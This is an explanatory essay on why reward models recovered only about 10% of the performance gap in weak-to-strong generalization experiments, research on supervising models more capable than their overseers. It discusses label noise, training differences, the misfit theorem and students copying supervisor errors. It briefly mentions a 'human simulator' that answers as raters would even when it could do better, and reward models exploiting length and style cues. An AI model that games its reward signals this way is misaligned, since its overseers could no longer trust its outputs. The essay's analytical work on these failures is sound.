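# Why reward models recovered so little of the gap in weak-to-strong experiments

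## The 2023 experiment and its result for reward models

Chatbots such as ChatGPT start out as base models, which are neural networks trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Base models do not follow instructions reliably, and the standard method for turning one into an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two or more responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each response a single score, with preferred responses scoring higher. Finally, they train the assistant to produce responses that get high scores. The reward model stands in for the raters during most of the assistant's training, so its mistakes about their preferences can pass into the assistant.

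All of this relies on raters who can tell a good response from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. A rater could not check whether the code does what the user asked or whether it is safe to run. People would still supply labels, but they would understand less than the model they were training, and nobody knows how that model would behave on the cases its raters could not judge.

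Superhuman assistants don't exist yet, so Burns and colleagues at OpenAI ran the experiment with a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system. The large model might learn to copy the small one, mistakes included. The hope was that it would do better because it had already learned a great deal in pretraining. If it can write complicated code, it presumably has some grasp of whether code meets a request, and the small model's labels would only have to draw out that knowledge. Burns and colleagues called it weak-to-strong generalization when the large model ends up better than its supervisor.

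### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A comparison is one data point of preference data. It consists of a prompt $d$, two responses $c_1$ and $c_2$, and a label $y$, which is 1 if the rater preferred $c_2$ and 0 otherwise. To build a reward model, Burns and colleagues took a base model and replaced its final layer, which normally gives a probability for every possible next word, with a layer that has a single output. That output is the score $M(d,c)$. The model reads the prompt twice, once with each response, and the difference between the two scores determines the predicted probability that the rater preferred $c_2$:

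$$p = \sigma\big(M(d,c_2) - M(d,c_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same setup on public data, traces the formula to a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952.

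With human labels, training pushes up the probability that the model gives to the response the rater chose. Weak labels need a small change, because the weak supervisor supplies a probability $q$ where the rater supplied a choice. Le and colleagues derive the loss by treating $q$ as the bias of a coin: the rater's choice comes up $c_2$ with probability $q$, and the loss is the average penalty over the two ways the coin can land,

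$$L = -\big[\,q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

This is the cross-entropy between the supervisor's probability and the student's, and it is smallest when $p = q$. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that $c_2$ is clearly the better of two completions, but the weak supervisor is unsure and gives it a probability of 0.6, while the student recognizes that it is better and gives it 0.95. The student's loss on that pair is about 1.23. If it had also given 0.6, its loss would have been about 0.67. The loss therefore penalizes the student for being more certain than its supervisor, even when the student is right. Because the loss does not reward the student for doing better than the labels, any improvement has to come from what it learned in pretraining.

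### The steps of the experiment

For reward models the procedure ran as follows.

1. The team split its comparison data in half and trained a small model on the first half, using the human labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor predicted the outcome of every comparison in the second half. These predictions, in the form of probabilities, are the weak labels. The split matters because a supervisor that labeled its own training data could partly repeat the human labels it had already seen.
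3. The team trained a larger model on the second half with the weak labels as targets. This is the strong student, and it never sees a human label. When the training uses only the loss above, with nothing added, it is naive finetuning.
4. The team also trained the same larger model on human labels. This is the strong ceiling, and its accuracy shows roughly what the larger model can do on the task when the supervision is good.

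They then tested all three models on comparisons that none of the models had trained on. Accuracy is the share of these comparisons on which a model gives a higher score to the response the human rater preferred, so the human labels are treated as the truth. The team did not train an assistant against the resulting reward models.

The experiment used base models from the GPT-4 family, which share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. The largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The series does not include the released models called GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so "GPT-2-level" describes only roughly how capable a model is. The team ran the procedure on many pairings of a smaller supervisor with a larger student and reported most results as curves over those pairings.

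The comparison data came from a mixture of datasets that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. OpenAI has not released the data, so outsiders can repeat the procedure but not this measurement.

Someone supervising a superhuman model would have no ceiling to compare against, because nobody could supply the correct labels. Burns and colleagues had the correct labels and used them for evaluation, and they admit to checking against them many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that development.

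### Performance gap recovered

Raw accuracy is awkward to compare across tasks, since two points can be a large gain on one task and a trivial one on another. The team therefore reported the performance gap recovered (PGR), the student's gain over the weak supervisor divided by the ceiling's gain over the weak supervisor:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

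Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 for a student no better than its supervisor and 1, or 100%, for one that matches the ceiling. In a hypothetical case, the weak supervisor's accuracy is 65%, the student's is 66% and the ceiling is 75%. The student gained one point out of a possible ten, so PGR is 10%. If the ceiling were 67%, the same gain would give a PGR of 50%.

The second case shows how much PGR depends on its denominator. When the ceiling is barely above the weak supervisor, a difference of a fraction of a point in accuracy can change PGR enormously, and the score has no upper or lower limit. Le and colleagues report a PGR of 1537.5% for one method on one public dataset and −1315.4% for another method elsewhere. Neither figure is much help in judging how good the student was, so the accuracies behind a PGR are worth knowing wherever a source gives them.

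### Naive finetuning on the three tasks

Burns and colleagues ran the experiment on language benchmarks, chess puzzles and reward modeling. The student beat its supervisor in nearly every pairing on all three, but how far it got toward the ceiling varied a lot.

The language benchmarks were 22 public classification datasets that cover ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar subjects. The team converted each into a yes-or-no task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy. Naive finetuning recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors and students that had many orders of magnitude more compute, and it often recovered more than 50% for the largest students. Recovery increased with the size of both the supervisor and the student. The paper's introduction gives about half as the typical recovery when a GPT-2-level model supervises GPT-4. Its detailed results put the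 median at about 25% for the smallest supervisor with the largest student, so "about half" is somewhat high for the widest gaps.

The figure people tend to remember from the paper, nearly 80% of the gap recovered, comes from the language tasks. The team got it by adding a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, not by naive finetuning. In *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the blog post announcing the paper, OpenAI wrote that this method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data".

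For chess, the models saw a position from a lichess.org puzzle and had to name the best next move. The weak labels were moves without probabilities. The team trained the weak supervisor on 50,000 puzzles and the student on another 50,000. With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero, and larger students were no more accurate. PGR could exceed 40% when the gap between supervisor and student was small, but for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew, the opposite of the language result. Some large students with much weaker supervisors did worse than a model of the same size with no chess finetuning, so in those cases the weak labels did harm.

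On reward modeling, the students usually recovered roughly 10% of the gap. PGR almost never exceeded 20%, even when the student was only a little larger than its supervisor. Every reward model in the sweep, from the smallest supervisor to the best ceiling, had an accuracy between roughly 60% and 72%, whereas the plots for the language tasks run from 50% to 100%.

### How unusual the reward-model result is

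Reward modeling generally did worst of the three tasks, but with the smallest supervisors chess was just as bad and arguably worse, since its PGR was near zero. Chess recovered well once the supervisor was nearly as large as the student, so its poor results seem to come from the width of the gap. Reward modeling recovered little even across narrow gaps, and Burns and colleagues describe its PGR as rising or roughly constant as the gap widened. The distance between supervisor and student could therefore explain the chess results, but it can't explain the reward modeling results on its own.

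The paper's headline figure makes the comparison between the three tasks look more direct than it is. Each task has a GPT-2-level supervisor, but the student is GPT-4 for language and chess and a GPT-3.5-level model for reward modeling. The reward-modeling ceiling also went through generative finetuning (further training on the text of the comparisons, ignoring the preference labels), which raises it, so the chart apparently measures the naive student's recovery against a higher ceiling than the main results do. The "roughly 10%" is the safer number to use because it comes from the sweep over many pairings, not from the chart. The data behind the tasks differ too, since the language result is a median over 22 datasets, some of which behaved quite differently from the median, while the reward-modeling result comes from a single mixture of data.

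Evidence from outside OpenAI agrees that weak supervision recovers little on preference data, without showing that preference data is special. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, built a test from public chat-preference datasets, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model as supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter model as student. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand, and their best PGR was 0.23. But the team also built tests on checking mathematical answers and computer code, and most of its baselines there came out around 0.2 as well. (AI agents that the team set to work on the problem later reached 0.97 on the chat data, so 0.23 is a limit on those four methods and not on the task.)

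In 2023, Burns and colleagues concluded from the three sets of results that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models without further work. The 2024 conference version, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues), replaced "will likely" with "may". The reward-model result bears on that claim more directly than the other two, since training a reward model is a step of RLHF, unlike solving chess puzzles. Burns and colleagues also gave a reason to think the setup makes the students' results look better than they would be for a superhuman model. Pretraining text already contains human judgments of many kinds, so a large model has in effect seen strong performance before the experiment begins. A superhuman model would not have read any examples of superhuman judgment, so its knowledge might be harder to draw out.

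### An open question

The paper does not explain why naive finetuning worked relatively well on the language tasks and relatively poorly for reward modeling. Burns and colleagues list this question first among their scientific questions for future work, and it is also first in the 2024 version.

Several explanations are possible, and more than one could be true. Human raters often disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better, and this noise would lower the ceiling on accuracy and leave a small gap that is hard to measure. Training also differed between the two settings. Reward models saw their data once with no early stopping, while the language models trained for two passes and stopped early according to the weak labels. This alone could account for some of the difference. A third possibility is that the student learns to imitate the weak supervisor, including its errors, more readily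 on preference data than on language benchmarks.

The last possible explanation is salience, meaning how readily available a concept is inside a pretrained model. A base model has read plenty of text about whether a statement is true or a review is positive, and a few weak labels may be enough to bring out those concepts. It may have no such ready-made concept of "the response that a rater would prefer". Burns and colleagues suggested this in 2024 as "a possible reason" for the poor reward-model result and tried generative finetuning to address it. This raised PGR, but they still listed the cause as unknown.

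## Noisy human comparisons and what the recovery score measures

Much of the argument that noisy human labels explain the 10% recovery fails once one works out how noise affects PGR. Noise is still a natural explanation to try first, since no model can reliably predict a label that a different rater would have reversed, and papers on reward modeling agree that the labels are noisy. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the training signal as weak, noisy and subjective, since a label records only that one imperfect answer beat another, often narrowly and for reasons the rater did not state. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) treats human choices as noisy evidence of an underlying preference. But neither paper is about weak-to-strong training, and Burns and colleagues do not propose label noise as the cause of their result, so applying it there is an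 inference.

### How disagreement limits accuracy

Suppose that a fraction $m$ of raters would pick the more popular of two responses, where $m$ is between 0.5 and 1. The best a model can do is always pick the more popular response, and it will then match a single rater's label with probability $m$. Two raters chosen at random agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. Averaging over all comparisons, and writing $A$ for the average rate of agreement between two raters, the best accuracy any reward model could reach is bounded on both sides:

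$$A \;\le\; \text{best accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

If two raters agreed on 73% of comparisons (an invented figure), the best possible accuracy would be between 73% and 84%. The lower bound applies when raters are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, and the upper bound applies when every comparison is equally contentious.

The ceilings in the ChatGPT experiment were no higher than about 72%. If noise alone set that limit, two raters would agree on between 60% and 72% of the comparisons. If they agreed on more than 72%, a better reward model could have scored higher. Burns and colleagues don't report how often their raters agreed, so outsiders can't check whether noise alone set the limit.

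Public data provides indirect evidence that the limit on accuracy probably has more to do with the data than with the model. Le and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models from two families, Llama and Qwen, on the original labels of several datasets. On Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, where each label is a single either-or choice, the two models scored 72.6% and 71.3%. On HelpSteer3, which uses graded preferences from several annotators, they scored 79.3% and 79.2%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the question is which answer is safer, they scored 89.3% and 88.1%. The two families differ by at most 1.3 points on any of these datasets, while each family's score varies by about 17 points across them. The comparison is loose, because the datasets differ in much besides their noise and a far larger model might do better on all of them.

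The labels must also contain some signal. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, cites a finding from InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, that reward models generalize well to raters who did not supply the training labels. Raters must therefore share a good part of their preferences.

The ceiling of about 72% for ChatGPT data looks similar to the ceiling for Anthropic's helpfulness data, and disagreement among raters probably limits both. But PGR is a ratio, so a low ceiling does not by itself make it low.

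### Random errors in the test labels

Let $a$ be a model's accuracy against correct labels. Suppose each test label is wrong with probability $e$, whatever the comparison and whatever the model answered. A right answer then matches the recorded label with probability $1-e$, and a wrong answer matches it with probability $e$, so

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

Subtracting one model's measured accuracy from another's removes the first $e$. What remains is the true difference multiplied by $1-2e$. PGR divides one such difference by another, and the factor cancels. Here is an invented case in which one label in five is wrong:

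| | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 60% | 62% | 80% | 20 points | 10% |
| $e = 0.2$ | 56% | 57.2% | 68% | 12 points | 10% |

Random errors in the test labels can compress the accuracies of all the models into a narrow range, the pattern seen in the reward-modeling results, but they can't reduce the performance gap recovered (PGR) from 50% to 10%.

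Wrong labels do make PGR harder to measure. Suppose the student and supervisor disagree on 15% of a test set of 2,332 comparisons, the size of the Anthropic helpfulness test set that Le and colleagues used. Only those 350 or so comparisons can produce a difference in accuracy, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points. A wrong label changes which model is marked correct but not whether the two disagree, so the standard error stays at about 0.8 points while the student's gain shrinks from 2 points to 1.2.

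If we ignore the smaller uncertainty in the gap itself, the 95% interval for PGR runs from about 2% to 18% with correct labels and from about −3% to 23% with noisy ones. Matching the precision of correct labels with noisy ones would take a test set 2.8 times as large. Burns and colleagues do not state how many comparisons they tested on, so the precision of their individual PGR values is unclear. Even the upper end of the wider interval is well below the 50% that the largest students often exceeded on language tasks.

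### Errors on close comparisons

The cancellation depends on errors being equally common wherever the models differ. They probably aren't in real preference data, because raters make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality.

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, sorted 512 comparisons from Anthropic's data by the difference between the scores it gave the two responses, and had GPT-4 judge each comparison 12 times. In the fifth of the data with the smallest differences, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on fewer than 40% of the comparisons and matched the original human label less than half the time. In the fifth with the largest differences, its verdicts were unanimous on more than half of the comparisons and matched the human label 83% of the time.

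Each fifth has only about 100 comparisons, so "less than half" can't be distinguished from chance. GPT-4 also stands in for a second human rater here. The reward model had already trained on these labels, so comparisons whose labels it could not fit would tend to end up with small differences, which exaggerates the pattern. Still, Lin and colleagues cite earlier work, including Anthropic's paper on its own data, that found human annotators inconsistent.

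They also calculated how many ratings are needed to estimate the share of raters who prefer one response. For a margin of error of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, it takes 97 ratings if raters are evenly split and 35 if they split nine to one. Most datasets have a single rating per comparison, which is not enough to tell a mistake from a close call.

Noise that is heavier on close comparisons can lower or raise PGR, depending on which comparisons the student's gain comes from. In the earlier example, the true accuracies were 60% for the weak supervisor, 62% for the student and 80% for the ceiling, so PGR was 10%. If labels are wrong on 5% of clear comparisons and 35% of close ones, and the ceiling's 20-point lead consists of 14 points from clear comparisons and 6 from close ones, the measured lead is 14.4 points. If the student's 2-point gain comes entirely from close comparisons,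 it shrinks to 0.6 points and PGR falls to about 4%. If it comes entirely from clear ones, it shrinks to 1.8 points and PGR rises to 12.5%.

So noise on close comparisons can more than halve PGR, or raise it a little. Reducing a true 50% to a measured 10% takes much more extreme conditions. With the same 5% error rate on clear comparisons, all of the student's gain would have to come from close comparisons and the rest of the ceiling's lead from clear ones, and raters would have to be wrong on 45% of the close ones. With raters so nearly split, the close comparisons would hardly have a right answer.

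### Errors that follow length

Raters can also make errors that a model can learn. *R-Align*, a paper on reward models that give reasons for their judgments, lists response length and formatting among the features that reward models may weigh too heavily because they happen to correlate with human preference. Le and colleagues report that the preferred response in Anthropic's helpfulness data is the longer one 59% of the time, so a rule that ignores content and always picks the longer response would score about 59%. The weakest reward models in the 2023 experiment scored about 60%, on different data. In the three harmlessness datasets, the preferred response is the longer one only 34% to 43% of the time, so picking the shorter response would work better there.

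Longer answers may often be better, but suppose raters sometimes choose a worse answer because it is long. Take 100 test comparisons, ten of which have wrong labels for this reason (the numbers are again invented). The weak supervisor has learned the same bias from its human labels. It matches eight of the ten wrong labels and is right on 58 of the other 90 comparisons, so its true accuracy is 60% and its measured accuracy is 66%. The student has partly lost the bias. It matches only six of the wrong labels and is also right on 58 of the others, so its true accuracy is 62% and its measured accuracy is 64%. The student is more accurate than its supervisor but scores lower on the test, and with a measured ceiling of 84%, PGR would be −11%.

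This version of the noise explanation could produce a result like OpenAI's, but only if the student stopped reproducing some of the raters' bad habits while the supervisor and the ceiling model still reproduced them. There is no direct evidence that this happened. Testing it would require more careful raters, or raters with more time, to label the same comparisons again, and the ChatGPT comparisons are not public.

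### Noise in the labels that train the models

The weak supervisor and the ceiling model are also trained on human labels, and noise there tends to raise PGR rather than lower it. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that reward models have trouble fitting noisy comparisons, which cause sharp fluctuations during training. If such labels lower the ceiling in the earlier example from 80% to 72%, and the supervisor and student stay at 60% and 62%, PGR rises from 10% to about 17% even though the student has not improved. Noise in the training labels can lower PGR only if it hurts the small supervisor more than the large ceiling model, which widens the gap.

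Label noise should also hurt the ceiling more than the student because the ceiling trains directly on the raters' choices, including their random slips. The student trains on the supervisor's predictions for comparisons whose human labels the supervisor has never seen. Those predictions depend only on the text, so they contain the supervisor's systematic errors but none of the raters' slips on those comparisons. They are also probabilities, so a close call can get a label near 0.5. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* recommends a similar treatment for noisy data, correcting the labels that look wrong and softening the ambiguous ones, and a weak supervisor does a crude version of this as a side effect.

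A student could then end up above its ceiling. In the experiments of Le and colleagues, a Llama student with naive finetuning reached 90.8% on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the ceiling was 89.3%. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, which had the lowest ceilings of their three helpfulness datasets, the Llama student reached 72.6%, the same as its ceiling, and recovered 99% of a gap of about three points. On HelpSteer3, where the ceiling was higher, it recovered 32%. If noisy labels kept PGR low, we would expect lower PGR on the Anthropic data than on HelpSteer3. The Anthropic result is at least one case of nearly full recovery with a low ceiling. But one pair of datasets is limited evidence, and these models, unlike OpenAI's base models, had already learned to follow instructions before the experiment.

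Burns and colleagues also tried a loss function designed for noisy labels, but it did no better than the usual cross-entropy. The test was preliminary, with little tuning, and they don't report a separate result for reward models, so it is only weak evidence against the noise explanation.

### When the gap is almost zero

Noise distorts PGR most when the gap is very small, as the accuracies behind the two extreme values from Le and colleagues show.

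The 1537.5% PGR comes from Qwen models on PKU-SafeRLHF. Averaged over three training runs, the weak supervisor's accuracy was 87.97% and the ceiling's was 88.05%. That 0.08-point gap is equivalent to about one of the 1,222 test comparisons. A student trained with the confidence loss reached 89.20%, 1.23 points above its supervisor, and 1.23 divided by 0.08 is 15.375. The ceiling's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.42 points between runs. With the same student accuracy, PGR would have been 246% if the ceiling had been 0.42 points higher, and −362% if it had been 0.42 points lower, which would have put it below the supervisor.

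The −1315.4% recovery score comes from Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the gap between the Qwen supervisor and the ceiling was 0.26 points, or about six comparisons out of 2,332. The student, which was trained with a different method, did perform worse than its supervisor, by 3.42 points.

Any single PGR value from a narrow gap between supervisor and ceiling deserves little weight, but small denominators don't explain the overall 2023 result. The gap between the weakest supervisor and the best ceiling was about 12 points, and the gaps between neighboring model sizes were smaller. If a supervisor is 2 points below the ceiling, a PGR of 10% is a gain of 0.2 points, which a test set of a few thousand comparisons could not distinguish from zero. But if chance dominated the ratio, the values would scatter widely on both sides of zero, whereas recovery in the 2023 experiment was almost always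 small and positive.

### Differences in training

Even with perfect labels, training would still differ between the language tasks and reward modeling, in more ways than the number of passes and early stopping.

| | Language tasks | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|
| Passes over the data | 2 | 1 |
| Batch size | 32 | 220 |
| Early stopping | Yes, using held-out weak labels | No |
| Class balancing | Yes | None described |
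| Output layer starts from | Pretrained weights for "0" and "1" | Pretrained weights for an arbitrary token |

Class balancing is the easiest explanation to dismiss. If 70% of the answers in a yes-or-no dataset are "yes", a model can gain accuracy by leaning toward "yes", so the team randomly dropped examples from any class that made up more than 55% of the data. Comparisons don't have this problem because the order of the two responses is arbitrary, and the reward model scores each response separately, so swapping them swaps the prediction. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on both kinds of task.

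The effects of batch size and the number of passes are harder to judge. For each training example, the language models got nearly 14 times as many weight updates as the reward models did. More updates give a student more chances to learn the task, but also to fit the supervisor's mistakes. More updates would also change the ceiling. If the reward models were undertrained, the ceiling may have been too low, which would have raised PGR. Burns and colleagues tuned their training settings for the language tasks on eight of the 22 datasets, using smaller models. They do not report results for reward models trained with those settings, which would be the obvious check.

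The starting weights of the output layer could give the language models a small advantage, because they already have separate outputs for "0" and "1", while the reward model's output initially has no connection to quality. Nobody has measured how much this matters, and it may be negligible after thousands of examples.

Early stopping is the only difference with a numerical estimate of its effect. Judging by the figures Burns and colleagues give for the language tasks, stopping according to the weak labels raised PGR by about 5 points compared with training to the end. Without it, the language results would still be well above the reward-modeling results. The chess results support this, since the chess models trained for five passes with no early stopping and still recovered more than 40% across narrow gaps, which the reward models never did.

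## Learning the weak supervisor's mistakes

Weak labels contain the supervisor's mistakes as well as what it has learned about the task, and naive finetuning gives the student no way to tell them apart. A student that reached the lowest possible loss on every comparison would make exactly the supervisor's mistakes and have a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues expect naive finetuning to end there if the training data were unlimited. In practice, students train on limited data and start from a large pretrained model, so they may learn the general idea behind the labels before the errors.

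Suppose a small supervisor has learned to recognize helpful answers fairly well and has also learned that long answers tend to win. Its labels usually fit the rule "prefer the more helpful answer", but they always fit the rule "predict what this small model would choose". Alignment theorists call a model that learns to predict its human teachers in this way a human simulator, because it gives the answer a human would give even when it could give a better one.

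### Where a student's gain comes from

Student-supervisor agreement is the share of test items on which the two models give the same answer. A comparison has only two possible answers, so models that agree are both right or both wrong, and the student gains nothing. When they disagree, exactly one of them matches the human label. Let $W$ be the share of all test comparisons on which they disagree and the student is right, and $L$ the share on which they disagree and the supervisor is right. Then

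$$\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy} = W - L, \qquad W + L = 1 - \text{agreement}$$

The gain can't exceed the rate of disagreement, and it gets that high only if the student wins every disagreement. Here are three invented cases with a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 72%, close to the extremes of the 2023 reward-model results:

| Agreement | Won by the student ($W$) | Lost by the student ($L$) | Gain | PGR |
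|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 8.1 points | 6.9 points | 1.2 points | 10% |
| 85% | 10.5 points | 4.5 points | 6 points | 50% |
| 95% | 5 points | 0 points | 5 points | 42% |

A student that agrees with its supervisor on 95% of comparisons recovers less than half of the gap, even if it is right in every disagreement. But the top row shows that a PGR of 10% doesn't require such high agreement. There, the student disagrees with its supervisor on 15% of comparisons and is right in 54% of those disagreements, barely better than chance. Per 100 comparisons, it corrects about 8 of the supervisor's 40 errors, copies the other 32, and makes about 7 new ones.

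The agreement rate also gives a minimum for how many errors the student and supervisor share. They can't both be right more often than the supervisor is, so if they agree on 85% of the test set and the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, they make the same mistake on at least 25% of it. Burns and colleagues found that agreement under naive finetuning was high on all three tasks, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. They conclude that students imitate some of the supervisor's errors.

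On preference data, some of this overlap comes from errors in the human labels. If a rater picked the worse response by accident, two models that both judge the comparison correctly will both be marked wrong. If 20% of the test labels were wrong, two perfect models would both be marked wrong on that 20% of the test set. Agreement therefore overstates imitation when the human labels are noisy.

### The misfit theorem

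Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a stronger relation between disagreement and gain, for a more restricted kind of problem. Their models predict a number, such as the solubility of a molecule, and train with squared loss. The distance between two models is the average squared difference between their predictions. A model's error is its distance from the truth, and the misfit is the distance that remains between the student and the weak labels after training. The theorem is

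$$\text{error(student)} \;\le\; \text{error(supervisor)} - \text{misfit}$$

If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the student differs from the weak labels by 0.03, the student's error is at most 0.07.

The proof assumes nothing about the supervisor but several things about the student. The student keeps its pretrained representation fixed and learns only a function on top of it, typically a linear layer. The set of functions it can learn must be convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two is also in the set. One function in the set must match the truth exactly, and training must find the function in the set closest to the weak labels.

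Each function can be pictured as a point, and the functions available to the student as a convex region that contains the truth, $T$. The weak labels, $F$, usually lie outside the region, because the student's representation can't express some of the small model's errors. Training takes the student to $S$, the point in the region closest to $F$. The angle at $S$ between the lines to $F$ and $T$ must be at least 90 degrees, since otherwise a small step from $S$ toward $T$ would stay inside the region and get closer to $F$. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance from $F$ to $T$ is then at least the sum of the squared distances from $F$ to $S$ and from $S$ to $T$. Rearranging gives the inequality.

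Misfit is the part of the supervisor's error that the student was unable to learn. If the student can express the supervisor's function exactly, it copies all of the supervisor's mistakes. Misfit helps only because the student can express the true function. When Charikar and colleagues instead used the network with the better representation as the supervisor, a larger misfit meant a larger loss of accuracy.

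A second version of the theorem covers a student that can only approximate the truth and sees a finite number of examples, but it adds error terms. In experiments on synthetic and molecular data, the gain was close to the misfit, in line with the theory.

Reward models break most of these conditions. They train with cross-entropy, and in the 2023 experiment the training changed all of the student's weights, so there was no fixed representation. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the theorem to cross-entropy in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. Ordinary training minimizes the KL divergence $D(q\,\|\,p)$, a measure of how far the student's probability $p$ is from the supervisor's probability $q$, but their proof requires minimizing the reverse, $D(p\,\|\,q)$. It also requires a convex set of functions, which a linear layer followed by a sigmoid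 does not provide, so they trained a weighted average of 100 such layers. Their result bounds the loss but guarantees nothing about accuracy, which PGR measures.

They tested it on four of the five datasets in OpenAI's public code for the 2023 experiment. They left out the fifth, Anthropic's preference data, because OpenAI's published results on it were extremely noisy and no model seemed to beat random guessing. Charikar and colleagues' experiments do not include preference comparisons either. For reward models, the theorem is useful mainly for explaining how a student can avoid copying its supervisor's errors. The student has to be able to express the right answer but not those errors. The theorem gives no reason to expect reward models to recover 10% of the gap rather than 50%.

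### Accuracy that rises and then falls

The 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues has direct evidence of imitation in reward models. They measured each student's accuracy on human labels during training. Accuracy typically rose until the end when the student was only a little larger than its supervisor. When the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before the student had gone through the data once.

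The students seem to have learned the supervisor's tendencies well enough to repeat its errors on new comparisons. Memorizing individual labels, which is what overfitting usually means, would not explain the decline, because the students saw each comparison only once.

To estimate how much the later part of training reduced accuracy, the team tried ground-truth early stopping, which halts training when accuracy on the human labels peaks. This is cheating because it uses those labels. On reward modeling it typically raised PGR by about 5 percentage points. On the language tasks it raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping according to the weak labels.

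Five points of PGR is a small amount of accuracy, only 0.6 points when the ceiling is 12 points above the supervisor. Burns and colleagues also warn that the best accuracies may be slightly too high, because the peak of a noisy curve is partly luck. Some of the 5 points, and some of the 15, could therefore be measurement noise.

On all three tasks, larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did. On the language tasks, agreement fell most steeply on examples the supervisor got wrong, and the reward models showed similar trends. Burns and colleagues found this surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit its labels. They suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

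As students grew, they copied their supervisors less, but recovery clearly improved only on the language tasks. On reward modeling it rose slightly at most, and on chess it fell along with agreement. (Chess has many possible moves, so two models can disagree and both be wrong, and the identity for two-way choices does not hold there.) If copying were the main obstacle, recovery should have improved on all three kinds of task. A reward model that recovers 10% of a 12-point gap gains 1.2 points, so unless it agreed with its supervisor almost 99% of the time, it must have been wrong in some of the cases where they disagreed.

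### Which errors a student copies

In the misfit theorem, only the size of the misfit matters, because any departure from the weak labels moves the student closer to the truth. Charikar and colleagues note that this need not hold for classification, where the kind of error may also matter. Burns and colleagues tested whether the kind of error matters by changing the errors in the weak labels, but they used only language tasks and no comparisons.

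One set of experiments used simple linear classifiers, trained on the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for science questions from the SciQ dataset. Each supervisor could use only the first $k$ features, while its student could use those and more, so the student could reproduce its supervisor exactly. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions and labeled another 13,000. The students were barely more accurate than their supervisors, and agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were correct.

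The team then randomly flipped true labels until they were only as accurate as the supervisors' labels had been. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. In a third version, the labels came from a supervisor that used 300 features, with random flips added. The students recovered roughly the accuracy that this supervisor had before the flips, which means they removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

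If one label in five is flipped at random, the average label for a given kind of question still puts 0.8 on the right answer. Predicting 0.8 minimizes the loss, so with enough data the student learns to predict 0.8 and picks the right answer despite the flips. But if the flips follow a pattern, the average label is wrong for questions that fit the pattern, and a student that can recognize the pattern lowers its loss by learning it.

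Students handled random errors better than any other kind, which counts against random noise in the training labels as the sole cause of the reward-model result. Adding random noise to the weak labels to discourage imitation made students copy the supervisor less closely, especially early in training, but it did not improve their final accuracy.

Burns and colleagues also made sets of artificial weak labels for several language datasets, with the same error rate as a real weak supervisor. They flipped the correct labels on random examples, on those with the longest or shortest prompts, or on those where the ceiling model was least confident or most confidently correct. PGR varied enormously between these sets. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training. With a real supervisor's labels, they often improved for a while and then began to learn the errors. When the errors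 were on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster.

In the most extreme test, every prompt ended with the weak supervisor's verdict on whether the answer was correct, followed by a request for the student's own view. The student could then fit the weak labels perfectly by reading them from the prompt. Average PGR under naive finetuning fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002, with an uncertainty of 0.003.

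### Length and style

A reward model that scored responses mostly by length would create a similar situation, because the student can detect a response's length as easily as it could read that sentence. Published evidence suggests that reward models do rely on such cues. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 responses with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and found a strong correlation between score and length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five cues that a program can measure without understanding the response: length in characters, number of paragraphs, overlap with the words of the prompt, and the amounts of bold text and exclamation marks.

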